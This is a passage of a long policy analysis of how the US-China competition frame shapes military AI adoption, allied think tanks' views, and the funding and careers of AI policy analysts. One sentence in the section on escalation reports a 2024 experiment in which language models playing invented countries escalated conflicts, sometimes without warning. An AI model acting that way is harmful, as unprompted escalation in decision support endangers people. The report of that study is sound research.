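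A year earlier, Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project had proposed a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps in its report *Offset X Evolved* (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*). The resemblance extends to the word "offset", but a command for digital technology is broader than one for drones, and the similarity is only weak evidence that Hegseth's staff drew on the proposal.

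### The argument from speed

Advocates of rapid adoption argue that the Pentagon should field AI as soon as it can, because machines decide faster than people and the side that decides faster tends to win in battle. They consider delay a greater risk than an imperfect system.

The claim that machines are faster is strongest for narrow tasks. Work cited Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those heading for open ground. He also cited electronic warfare, where an aircraft that met an unfamiliar radar signal used to bring a recording home for analysts to study. A learning system could find a response during the flight. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* extends the claim to headquarters, arguing that AI can cut the time for decisions from days to minutes and that traditional staffs are too slow to compete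 with China. The gain in speed is less certain there, because a headquarters also spends time obtaining approval and settling what an operation is for.

Fighting in Ukraine supports the claim that the faster side wins, at least in single engagements. Ukrainian commanders told American officials before 2016 that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio. A unit that took longer than that to move would not have survived.

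The conclusion, however, is about speed in procurement rather than speed in battle. An extra six months of testing would not slow a missile defence that reacts in one second. The conclusion also assumes, as Schmidt and Work did in 2021, that delay does more harm than mistakes made in haste. Hegseth's strategy offers no evidence for this either. This assumption is plausible for cyber defence and cheap drones, where opponents constantly change their methods, but much less so for software that helps choose whom to kill.

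### Objections and replies

Critics' most direct objection is that without good evaluation, working faster means making mistakes faster. In a hypothetical case, a staff that approves 50 targets a day and gets 2 percent wrong makes one mistake a day. A system with the same error rate that approves 1,000 targets a day makes 20. In 2003 highly automated American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and a US Navy jet for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that during the war in Gaza they often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a militant, though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants.

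Under Hegseth's strategy, troops will find faults by using the systems, with feedback "within days not years". That works for office software, where faults do little harm. The law is a better safeguard. Section 1533 of the 2026 authorisation act, which Congress passed a month before the strategy, calls for common methods of testing and assessing AI models, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a guide for Pentagon programme managers, sets the act's binding requirements beside the strategy's demand for speed. The waiver board cannot waive statutes, so these requirements still apply.

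Escalation is a second worry, which the advocates themselves raised early. Work and Brimley warned that with autonomous systems, "managing stability during periods of tension may become far more difficult". In a RAND war game of a future Asian crisis, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. In a 2024 experiment led by Juan-Pablo Rivera, five language models each played a set of invented countries, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes without warning. Developers have since replaced those models. Both exercises show a way for speed to cause harm even when every machine works as designed, though they cannot show how real governments would behave.

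Work replied that only people should decide to use lethal force, except that machines must be free to defend against attacks too fast for humans to react to. Pentagon policy still requires senior approval before the military employs lethal autonomous weapons, but The Cipher Brief reports that critics fear the pace of machine warfare will eliminate that requirement. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the policy defines such a weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which excludes a system that proposes targets for a hurried officer to approve.

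The gains are also unproven. Work said of the earlier offsets, "We know it works," but Gentile and colleagues point out that NATO never had to fight the Soviet invasion those offsets were meant to stop, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped it. The war in Ukraine is a better test. Quick adaptation has been an advantage there, since each side has had to keep changing its drones to get past the other's jamming, but more than four years of full-scale war have not brought either side a quick victory. This fits Work's own expectation, reported by Breaking Defense at the time, that any advantage from AI would be short-lived because rivals could use the same commercial technology.

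### How much of this was about China

China mattered most at the beginning. The enemy in the 1990s war games was modelled on it. In 2015 Work planned for both China and Russia, which had just seized Crimea, but he called China the more enduring challenge. Officials still spoke of the two together in October 2016, when USNI News (2016) reported that the Pentagon regarded them as "pacing competitors". Replicator is the clearest case of a programme the Pentagon justified by China alone.

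Budget pressure also favoured unmanned systems. Weisgerber (2014), in *Think Tank*, reported the 2014 paper as being about tight budgets and replacing expensive people with robots. Work himself observed that all the earlier offsets came when defence spending was low. Tight budgets would have given the Pentagon a reason to buy unmanned systems even without competition from China, though probably not ones designed to operate across the Pacific.

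By 2026 Ukraine had become the main public argument for autonomous warfare. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a speech in which Hegseth drew the case for the command from "Ukraine's lesson", and none of the remarks it quotes mentions China. Hegseth also named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril, to help lead a study of future warfare, and both men's companies stand to gain from its conclusions.

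The Pentagon's purchases should make its priorities clearer. Small drones that fly a few miles suit a land war like Ukraine's, while a war over Taiwan would require aircraft and boats that can cross hundreds of miles of sea. If the Pentagon spends most of the $74 billion on short-range drones, the war in Ukraine and the manufacturers will have influenced the force more than competition with China did.

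## Security think tanks in allied capitals

CSIS (2025) concludes that the success of American chip controls depends on whether allies such as the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan can apply controls of their own. Analysts in allied capitals therefore advise governments whose cooperation Washington needs. Most of these analysts accept the American account of China as a rival. But their countries are unlikely to lead the world in AI, so they worry less about who is ahead and more about what would happen if the United States or China cut them off.

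### Canberra and the Critical Technology Tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra is the allied think tank that comes closest to framing AI as strategic competition with China. The Australian government founded it in 2001 as an alternative source of defence advice and still owns it. The only centre now listed under ASPI's programme on AI and security is the China and AI Policy Centre.

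ASPI's best-known product is the Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their research in 74 technologies. For each technology, ASPI takes the most-cited 10 percent of papers published over five years and ranks countries by how many of those papers they produced. In the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, ASPI put China first in 69 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. The United States had narrowly led in the three that China gained, one of which was natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. Coughter, writing for the American innovation body SSTI, reports that in an earlier version of the tracker, which covered 64 technologies, the United States led in 60 of them between 2003 and 2007.

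ASPI also rates the risk that a country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk as high if the leading country publishes more than three times as many top papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten best institutions. China now has a high-risk rating in 41 technologies, including machine learning and autonomous systems, up from 33 a year earlier.

ASPI acknowledges that the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current level of technology, but says research effort indicates the future level. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* reports that the previous update gave China a high monopoly rating in generative AI. Yet in 2026 Chinese models were still seven or eight months behind American ones. One likely reason is that the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret, so nobody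 can cite it. ASPI could reply that the research will produce results later, but nobody could check that claim unless ASPI said how much later.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. Iran ranked fourth in research on drones and swarms between 2011 and 2015, and a few years later Russia was buying Iranian attack drones for its war in Ukraine. That supports ASPI's view. Japan ranks in the top five in only three of the 74 technologies, yet it makes chipmaking tools that the United States had to negotiate over in 2023. Japan's leverage comes from manufacturing skill, which citations measure poorly.

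Citation counts also favour countries whose researchers cite each other. In *Paper Tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay compared how often scientists cite their compatriots with the rate expected from the size of each country's research output. China had the strongest home bias of any major country in nearly every field. After they corrected for this bias, China ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their ranking covers science in general, so it does not show which of ASPI's 69 Chinese leads would disappear with the same correction.

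The monopoly ratings are probably more fragile than the leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 52 of the top 100 papers in a field and the United States has 16. China's total is 3.25 times the American total, enough for the first half of the monopoly test. If five of the Chinese papers were in the top group only because of extra domestic citations, excluding them would lower the ratio to 2.9 and the field would lose its high rating, although China would remain far ahead.

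The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, published two commentaries in October 2026 that do not start from the ranking. *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race* makes adaptation the goal for a middle-sized country. *The AI “enthusiasm” gap is a dangerous misnomer* goes further and rejects the idea that China gains an advantage because its public likes AI more. It objects that this idea pushes Americans to give up a debate that a democracy needs.

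### ASPI's funding and the Varghese review

ASPI publishes its income in unusual detail. ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of A$14.3 million for the year to June 2025:

| Source | Amount (A$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department, grant for Canberra | 4.0 | 28% |
| Defence department, grant for the Washington office | 2.5 | 17% |
| Other Australian federal funding | 3.0 | 21% |
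| Foreign governments | 1.4 | 10% |
| Arms companies | 0.4 | 3% |
| Other companies | 1.1 | 8% |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 13% |

The defence department also paid for workshops and smaller projects, which brings its share to just over half. The US State Department gave about A$790,000, more than half of the money from foreign governments. Australia's Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, paid A$164,800 towards the tracker.

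Critics such as Bob Carr, a former foreign minister, have long accused ASPI of a one-sided, pro-American view of China. ASPI told a Senate committee that it discloses all its funders, that its charter requires independence, and that it has no institutional views because each analyst writes in their own name. Disclosure lets readers look for bias, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep a funder happy. Arms companies get most of the attention but provide only 3 percent of ASPI's income, while ASPI could not easily survive without the defence department's money.

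In 2024 the Australian government asked Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign ministry, to examine the roughly A$40 million a year it spends on outside strategic research. His *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (2024) made 14 recommendations. He found the sector's output "overall mixed", according to Capital Brief's *Labor wants permanent say on ASPI board appointments*.

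In its response that December, the Australian Government agreed to stop paying for ASPI's Washington office, saying the embassy should speak for Australia there. It agreed in principle to put observers on the boards of think tanks whose running costs it pays, and accepted that ministers should set the sector's research priorities every year. Without the Washington grant, ASPI's income for 2024–25 would have been A$11.8 million, slightly less than the A$12.2 million in ASPI's *2023–24 Annual Report* (2025).

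Justin Bassi, ASPI's director, called the changes a pattern of "greater government control", in remarks quoted in Senator Paterson's *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line after Varghese review*. Peter Jennings, who ran ASPI before him, told PS News (2025) that officials had repeatedly tried to muzzle the institute. Strategic Analysis Australia's *The Varghese review* says some journalists knew the review as the "get ASPI" review, but Jennings directs that organisation, so its account is not independent of his.

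A government that spends public money on research may reasonably ask for work on subjects it needs to understand. But the government also says it values think tanks because they test official assumptions, and they will do that less well if ministers choose the subjects. The new arrangement is already in use, and Australian Defence Magazine's *Government announces strategic policy program* (2026) describes an open competition for A$59 million over five years, in which applicants should consider both the government's research priorities and its defence strategy. Demand for such money is high. In a separate round that month, the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Strategic Policy Grants Program announcement* (2026) named 15 winners from 199 applications.

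### London, Berlin, Paris and The Hague

In London, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) reached almost the opposite conclusion from ASPI. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, published in June 2021, compared 15 countries on strategy, intelligence, industry, offensive capability and other measures. It placed the United States alone in the top tier and China in the second, alongside Britain, Australia and others. IISS expected America's superiority in digital industry to last at least ten years, and thought its alliances strengthened that superiority. It was assessing cyber power, of which AI is only a part, and it was writing before AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. The forecast now looks too confident, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones in hacking. But the IISS method did have the advantage of assessing what states could do, rather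 than counting what their scientists publish, as ASPI does.

*The Post-October 7 World*, a collection of essays that CSIS published in 2023, is the most convenient record of opinion in several other capitals. In it, Allen, Yeon and colleagues set out to correct an American debate about the 2022 chip rule that had paid too little attention to allies. Julian Ringhof and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, who worked at the Berlin technology think tank now called interface, wrote the German essay. They say Germany was already overhauling its foreign policy and export controls. That July, the German government had published its first China strategy, which calls China a competitor, a rival and also a partner, a word American strategy documents rarely use for China.

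Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, wrote the chapter on the European Union with Francesca Ghiretti. They complain that the EU is struggling to adapt its regulations to the new controls. Part of the difficulty is legal, because a ban on selling machines to China falls under both trade policy, which the EU runs, and national security, which its members control.

Institut Montaigne in Paris has published a much more suspicious account of American motives. In *U.S. Foreign Policy*, Allard and Blum use much of Washington's vocabulary, including the "zero-sum game" with China and the Sputnik comparison, but mostly to explain American behaviour. They write that the United States made aid to Ukraine conditional on a minerals deal and wanted to move half of Taiwan's chip production to America. They also think technology companies' interests may be overriding the government's.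 They conclude that Europe should choose strategic sectors, which they don't name, and diversify its suppliers, or risk "irreversible vassalization".

Rem Korteweg of the Clingendael Institute in The Hague wrote the Dutch essay in the CSIS collection, *How the Netherlands Followed Washington's October 7 Export Restrictions*. As its title indicates, Washington moved first, but the Dutch government adapted the policy. The 2023 Dutch rule requires a licence for listed machines whatever their destination and does not mention China, so officials could present it as a national security measure and avoid openly joining an American campaign.

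### Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei

Kazuto Suzuki, who directs the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, calls the Japanese approach "strategic indispensability". Japan aims to control products that other countries can't do without, so that they have a reason not to put pressure on it. This is similar to the American chokepoint argument, but Washington wants to use chokepoints to hold China back, while Japan wants them partly to protect itself. A Japanese tool that an American chip factory needs also gives Tokyo some bargaining power with Washington.

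South Korean analysts are more cautious because their companies have more to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China. In the CSIS collection, the economist Wonho Yeon asks for more coordination with the United States on export controls, but done quietly. The ROK-US Policy Brief (2025), from Seoul National University, describes South Korea as caught between economic dependence on China and security cooperation with the United States. It adds that American commitments have become less reliable, citing Washington's wavering over Ukraine and its tariff disputes with Canada.

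Others in Seoul look for commercial openings. In February 2025, the Trade Security Management Institute judged that tighter Japanese and Dutch export controls would do Korea limited harm and might help it, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. The institute treats the rivalry as a change in market conditions rather than a contest that Korea must help America win.

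Even in Taiwan, which China claims, not every analyst adopts Washington's frame in full. Chau-Chyun Chang warns in the CSIS collection that geopolitics "should not dilute" Taiwan's focus on mastering advanced technologies. Taiwan's importance to the United States rests heavily on its chip factories, so a Taiwanese analyst can fear China more than American analysts do and still object to a policy that would move those factories to Arizona.

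### Depending on America as well as China

Many of these positions differ from Washington's main premise, that a lead over China brings lasting power. Allied analysts reason that a country that relies on foreign chips, models or cloud services has to accept the supplier's terms. China might exploit that dependence, but so might the United States. Their remedy is national or European capacity, often called sovereign AI, which they think would be needed even if America's lead were secure.

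American policy has made this argument easier to believe. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted rules requiring licences for almost all AI chip exports worldwide. For transfers of more than 200,000 chips, the recipient country would have to agree to build AI data centres in the United States. The same month, South Korea began distributing the first part of a national pool of 10,000 graphics processors.

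The Korean pool has about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3, so it could support a respectable national model if one developer had all of it. But it is one-twentieth of the size at which the American draft rule would impose its special condition. A country that buys American chips also still depends on America, because the chips eventually wear out and it needs a licence to replace them.

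*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a paper on Australian access to frontier AI from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, accepts this limit in its title. ASPI prefers pooling resources, and argues in the tracker's 2026 update that Australia should join Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, because it can't match China's research spending alone. Some politicians want more independence than either proposal would bring. In September 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister in the Australian government, rejected leaving AI safety rules to companies or "to the superpowers", according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026).

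An ally could reduce its dependence on American AI more cheaply by downloading a capable Chinese model and running it on local machines, where Beijing could not switch it off. But the model might reflect the Chinese Communist Party's views or contain security flaws, which are among the dangers Remler describes. An ally that fears both powers therefore has to decide which risk is worse, and it cannot do so by appealing to "sovereignty."

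### How the arguments travel

Visiting fellows carry many of these ideas between capitals, since they learn their hosts' arguments and bring their own. ASPI's eight visiting fellows on secondment in 2024–25 included officials from Japan's defence ministry, South Korea's arms-procurement agency and France's armed forces ministry, as well as an American army officer. Léonie Allard, who co-wrote the Institut Montaigne article, is a visiting fellow at the Atlantic Council in Washington.

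Joint work and smaller exchanges also spread American questions. In September 2024 ASPI took part in a war-gaming workshop on nuclear deterrence with Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and defence research institutes from Japan and South Korea. *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls*, by Solís and Sheen, continued in writing a smaller discussion about technology competition with China and prospects for coordinating export controls among three countries. Participants at such a meeting can disagree about the answers, but the organisers have already chosen competition with China as the subject.

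Governments fund some of this exchange between countries. Besides the State Department's grants, ASPI received A$36,300 from the British High Commission for a collection of its own articles and A$91,000 from Japanese agencies for secondments. Allied money also goes to Washington, where the Korea Economic Institute is funded by a South Korean government research institute. CSIS produced its allied collection with help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor better known for its interest in catastrophic risks.

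AUKUS, the defence partnership formed by Australia, Britain and the United States in 2021, gives analysts in the three capitals a permanent common subject. Its aims are to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and, under a second "pillar", to jointly develop advanced technologies, including AI. ASPI's *Our Reports* lists an edition of the tracker devoted to AUKUS. ASPI also held an AUKUS dialogue in May 2025 and briefed the British official in charge of the partnership.

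Analysts in Canberra, Tokyo and Washington share workshops, funders and data, which makes them more likely to share mistakes. Their agreement about China is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they had studied the country separately. Their differences over dependence are some of the better evidence that allied analysts think for themselves, because Washington has no reason to encourage such differences.

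### Influence on their own governments

There is little evidence that these think tanks have changed their governments' policies, but plenty that they have access to policymakers. ASPI made formal submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries and to Britain's 2024 defence review, and answered many requests for briefings. The United States Studies Centre's *Shaping the future of AI* describes a dialogue on AI between officials and outside experts that two Australian government departments helped host in May 2026. The intelligence office's payment for the tracker is a stronger sign, because it shows that officials wanted the data enough to buy it. But none of these examples shows that a government would have made a different decision without the think tank.

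Some policies that think tanks appear to have influenced were under way before the think tanks wrote about them. Australia was already negotiating to join Horizon Europe when ASPI argued for joining. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chip tools followed months of American pressure, and the essays by Korteweg and Suzuki explained those decisions afterward. In Australia, ministers now also formally influence researchers through the annual priorities.

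Governments and political opinion may also affect which think tanks survive. The guests on *What are think tanks for?*, an October 2026 podcast (Lim), discuss the closure of China Matters, an Australian think tank whose analysis conflicted with the prevailing consensus. This is only one case, but if think tanks that disagree with the government tend to lose funding, the survivors will look influential merely because they agree with it.

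A specific proposal that officials had not already adopted would be a better test of ASPI's influence. ASPI made one on 2 December 2026. In a new report listed by Newsroom America, it asks the AUKUS partners to build a common framework for decisions on advanced technology, using military scenarios that they would write together. If the three governments adopt that design and their records show that it came from ASPI, the institute will have much better evidence of influence than its list of briefings.

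## Who pays the analysts and where they work next

Critics say ASPI's views on China follow from its dependence on Australia's defence department, and American think tanks face the same complaint. The complaint can mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

### Three charges

The first charge is that analysts write things they don't believe because donors want them to. Good evidence would be a draft that changed after a donor read it, or an analyst whose opinions changed whenever their funding changed.

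Another charge is that funders select analysts who already agree with them. Every analyst can be sincere and the field will still lean one way, because people who disagree don't get grants and find other work. A donor's written reasons for choosing an analyst would support this charge, as would proof that the analyst held the view before the money arrived. The best evidence would be a list of the proposals the donor turned down.

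The mildest criticism is that analysts, donors and officials share an outlook because they have similar training and have often held one another's jobs. On this view, donors fund analysts who already agree with them, and the funding does not cause the agreement. If this is right, analysts with very different backers should still agree on the main points.

If a donor who favours tight chip controls stopped giving, the effect would depend on why the analysts had agreed with the donor. If the donor had been paying for conclusions, the analysts' opinions would change. If the donor had been selecting people who already agreed, the analysts would keep their opinions but some would lose their jobs. If donors and analysts simply shared an outlook, other donors would probably step in and little would change.

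### Government and company money

RAND depends mostly on the American government. RAND's *How We're Funded* gives its revenue for the year to September 2025, after subcontracts, as $469.7 million:

| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Army, Air Force and other national security agencies | 184.9 | 39% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
| Health department and other federal agencies | 91.0 | 19% |
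| Donations and foundations | 91.4 | 19% |
| Foreign governments and international organisations | 11.8 | 3% |
| Private companies | 2.9 | 1% |
| Everything else | 29.4 | 6% |

No big American arms maker is among the clients and donors that gave RAND at least $100,000. The Pentagon matters far more. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its research topics, so by ordering more studies of China than of arms control, the Pentagon can shape RAND's work without changing any study's conclusions.

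CSIS has a wider mix of backers, including many companies with a direct interest in chip policy. CSIS's *Corporations*, an undated list, groups donors by size of gift:

- **$250,000 or more:** thirteen companies, five of which make weapons (General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX). Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm are also in this group.
- **$100,000 to $249,999:** ASML, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, among others.
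- **$50,000 to $99,999:** Nvidia, Meta and the Semiconductor Industry Association, among others.

The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each gave CSIS at least $250,000, according to its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list. CSIS's donor lists don't show what the money was for. The totals combine gifts for particular projects with gifts that CSIS can spend as it likes, according to *Our Donors*. A gift tied to a project on export controls would be much more worrying than the same sum for general costs.

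Witnesses before Congress have to be more exact about their funding. Poling (2025), a CSIS specialist on the South China Sea, gave a House subcommittee a list of government grants with dates and purposes. The Japanese embassy paid $11,800 towards a conference in 2023, and the American embassy in Tokyo paid $99,541 for work on cooperation with Japan and the Philippines in a crisis over Taiwan. If think tanks published this much detail about their AI projects, readers could compare each report with its sponsor.

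Large arms makers have long been among CNAS's supporters. Brookings, where some of the better-known doubters work, also takes money from technology companies. Its *Honor Roll* (2026) lists a gift from Amazon of between $500,000 and $999,999 in the year to June 2025.

Eric Schmidt funds his own Special Competitive Studies Project. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, points out that he also started a company in August 2023 to build AI attack drones for Ukraine. He therefore had a commercial interest in faster military adoption of AI while his project was recommending it. He had already recommended this as chairman of the AI commission more than two years before he started the company, so the company can't explain how he came to hold the view, though it does give him a reason to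 keep it.

### A donor with another worry

The largest private donor to this work may be Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One of its main concerns is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it never set out to help the United States beat China. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026.

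In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to create CSET. The reasons it gave in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* read like a criticism of the competition frame. It thought national security circles were "often overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents. It also feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make arms races and hasty first strikes more likely. It wanted to reduce those dangers by giving officials better advice.

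The foundation took part of this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, for CNAS. It had already paid for Danzig to promote the report, with $400,352 in September 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. Its published grants to the three think tanks come to about $145 million:

| Recipient | Published grants | Total |
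|---|---|---|
| CSET | Three, from 2019 to 2021 | $101.9 million |
| RAND | Five, from 2023 | $29.5 million |
| CNAS | Four, from 2018 | $14.0 million |

The CNAS figure includes a $5.1 million grant from July 2022, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, and a later grant of $8.3 million. CSET has had other backers, including the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $3 million in March 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*.

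A donor worried about AI races paid for CSET, the centre that worked out how to cut China off from advanced chipmaking. The worry and the funding can be consistent if, as some argue, a large lead leaves more time for safety. But a reader who knows only that CSET studies security and China would probably guess wrong about why its main donor supports it.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023, filed under risks from advanced AI, for RAND's president to spend at his discretion. He put some of it into a new centre for research on China. That centre is in the same RAND division as one on the geopolitics of AGI. RAND reports that the division's supporters include Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded work on AI catastrophe.

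These gifts let analysts study questions that no Pentagon office has asked, but they also make the analysts dependent on a few rich people. RAND says much of the research at its AI centre is "independently initiated and supported by donors". RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that contributions, including pledges counted when donors make them, rose from $32.7 million to $96.7 million in a single year. One unnamed donor accounted for about 68 percent, or roughly $35 million, of the pledges still unpaid in September 2025.

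### Careers

Jason Matheny was RAND's president when it received those gifts. He had worked on threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then run the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded CSET, sat on the AI commission and served in the Biden White House. He moved to RAND in 2022. Until December 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board. Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, joined the same trust in 2025.

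Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the National Security Council, where he led the work on the chip controls, and then to Anthropic, where he took charge of national security policy. Ben Buchanan, who was on CSET's founding team, became a White House adviser on AI and later returned to university teaching. People also move between donors and think tanks. Helen Toner advised Open Philanthropy on AI policy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing before she became CSET's first director of strategy.

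The Trump administration has recruited from different employers. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI and that David Sacks invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon.

These moves benefit the government, which would write bad rules if it hired nobody with experience of AI. But a future employer can influence an analyst much as a donor can, without ever appearing on a donor list. An analyst who hopes to join the next administration has a reason to avoid opinions that both parties dislike, and one who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to soften criticism of it.

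The timing suggests that Anthropic's money did not shape Chhabra's conclusion. He co-wrote the February 2020 CSET report that proposed exploiting hardware chokepoints, which came out before Anthropic existed. When Anthropic later hired him, he had already spent years arguing for a policy that the company supports. That is consistent with Anthropic choosing him for his views or for his expertise.

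### How companies use the frame

AI companies can use the competition frame to ask for things they want anyway, and a 2026 investigation by Transformer collects examples. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication.

Some companies wanted military contracts. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House armed services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Palantir, whose chief executive has warned that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Over roughly the same period, the Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. The investigation shows that the warnings and the contracts came close together, but not that one led to the other.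 Palantir was already a large military supplier, and the Pentagon had its own reasons for buying AI.

Other companies wanted lighter regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size instead of by how people used them. Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, according to Responsible Statecraft, and the group's advertisements presented regulation as helping China.

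OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan went furthest, mentioning China more than 30 times and bringing it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on the material companies use to train models. It helps to ask whether a company would want a policy even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI would still want cheaper training data, but it might not want some of the security measures, so its use of the China argument is better evidence for those measures.

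In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that would, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Nvidia and Anthropic both cite competition with China to support opposite chip policies, and each would profit from the policy it supports. Both may believe what they say, but an official who hears from either company should expect its patriotic argument to match its commercial interest.

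Transformer's article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main backer and also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article's conclusion, that talk of a race damages safety and cooperation, fits the worries Open Philanthropy expressed in 2019. But the article also names Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to China and mentions its close links with Anthropic, details that a publication protecting its donor would have left out. Readers can check the contracts and advertisements, but the article's judgments about motive are harder to check. Similar charges in Responsible Statecraft are not independent support, because the article there relies partly on an interview with Transformer's editor.

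### The charges against the cases

CSIS is a fair test of whether donors influence conclusions, because its donors include companies that lose money from different export controls. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's doubts about chip controls suit Nvidia, but their more favorable view of equipment controls doesn't suit ASML, the larger donor. Gifts of this size may be too small to have much influence. Donor lists also can't show whether a sponsor changed a draft, so they can't rule out influence.

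Coefficient Giving has funded people who reached opposite conclusions about China. It paid for CSET, whose research helped turn the competition frame into policy, and it pays for Transformer, which attacks the frame. This suggests that the foundation looks for people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously and lets them disagree about China, rather than paying for a particular conclusion. Toner fits this description, since she came to CSET from the foundation's staff and has argued that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about China should not decide American regulation.

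The evidence for selection is stronger, and some of it comes from the funder's own grant pages. In explaining its grant to CSET, Open Philanthropy praised Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies," said it believed he broadly shared its aims, and added that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in early 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million that August, so by then it evidently trusted the institution as well as Matheny. After he moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, citing his record at CSET and in the White House as one reason.

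Funders also influence which questions think tanks study. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent military AI from causing a war by mistake. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* describes another CNAS project, which used international dialogues to draft agreements on autonomous systems. CNAS was evidently willing to work on cooperation when paid to do so. The balance between rivalry and cooperation in a think tank's output may therefore reflect donors' requests as much as its analysts' beliefs. Lists of rejected proposals would help settle this, but donors rarely publish them.

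Selection by one donor can't fully explain why analysts agree, because donors with opposed interests accept the same starting point. Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite chip policies, and the Pentagon and Coefficient Giving worry about different disasters. Yet most of the analysts and officials they support or employ agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, and argue about how to do it. A shared outlook would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if China really were the most important fact about AI policy, and funding records can't show which explanation is right.

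## Whether the analysts form an epistemic community or serve existing state interests

The analysts may agree about staying ahead of China because they have studied the same problem and understood it the same way. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Its members can change what a government wants. Alternatively, American officials may already have wanted to beat China and taken up the experts who agreed with them.

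### Haas's definition and its rivals

The usual definition comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members of an epistemic community can belong to any profession, provided that they have recognised expertise, an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and four things in common:

1. values, which give them a reason to act
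2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and which policies would change the outcome
3. tests of validity, meaning agreed ways to weigh evidence and decide which claims are sound
4. a policy aim, which they pursue in the belief that people will be better off

Haas argues that governments turn to these groups when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. A government that doesn't know what a thinner ozone layer would do to its people can't tell whether banning the chemicals responsible is in its interest. The scientists who explain the damage therefore help determine what the government wants, as well as how to get it. Haas focuses on the experts' influence and accepts that their shared knowledge may be false, so AI analysts could meet all four criteria and still be wrong about China.

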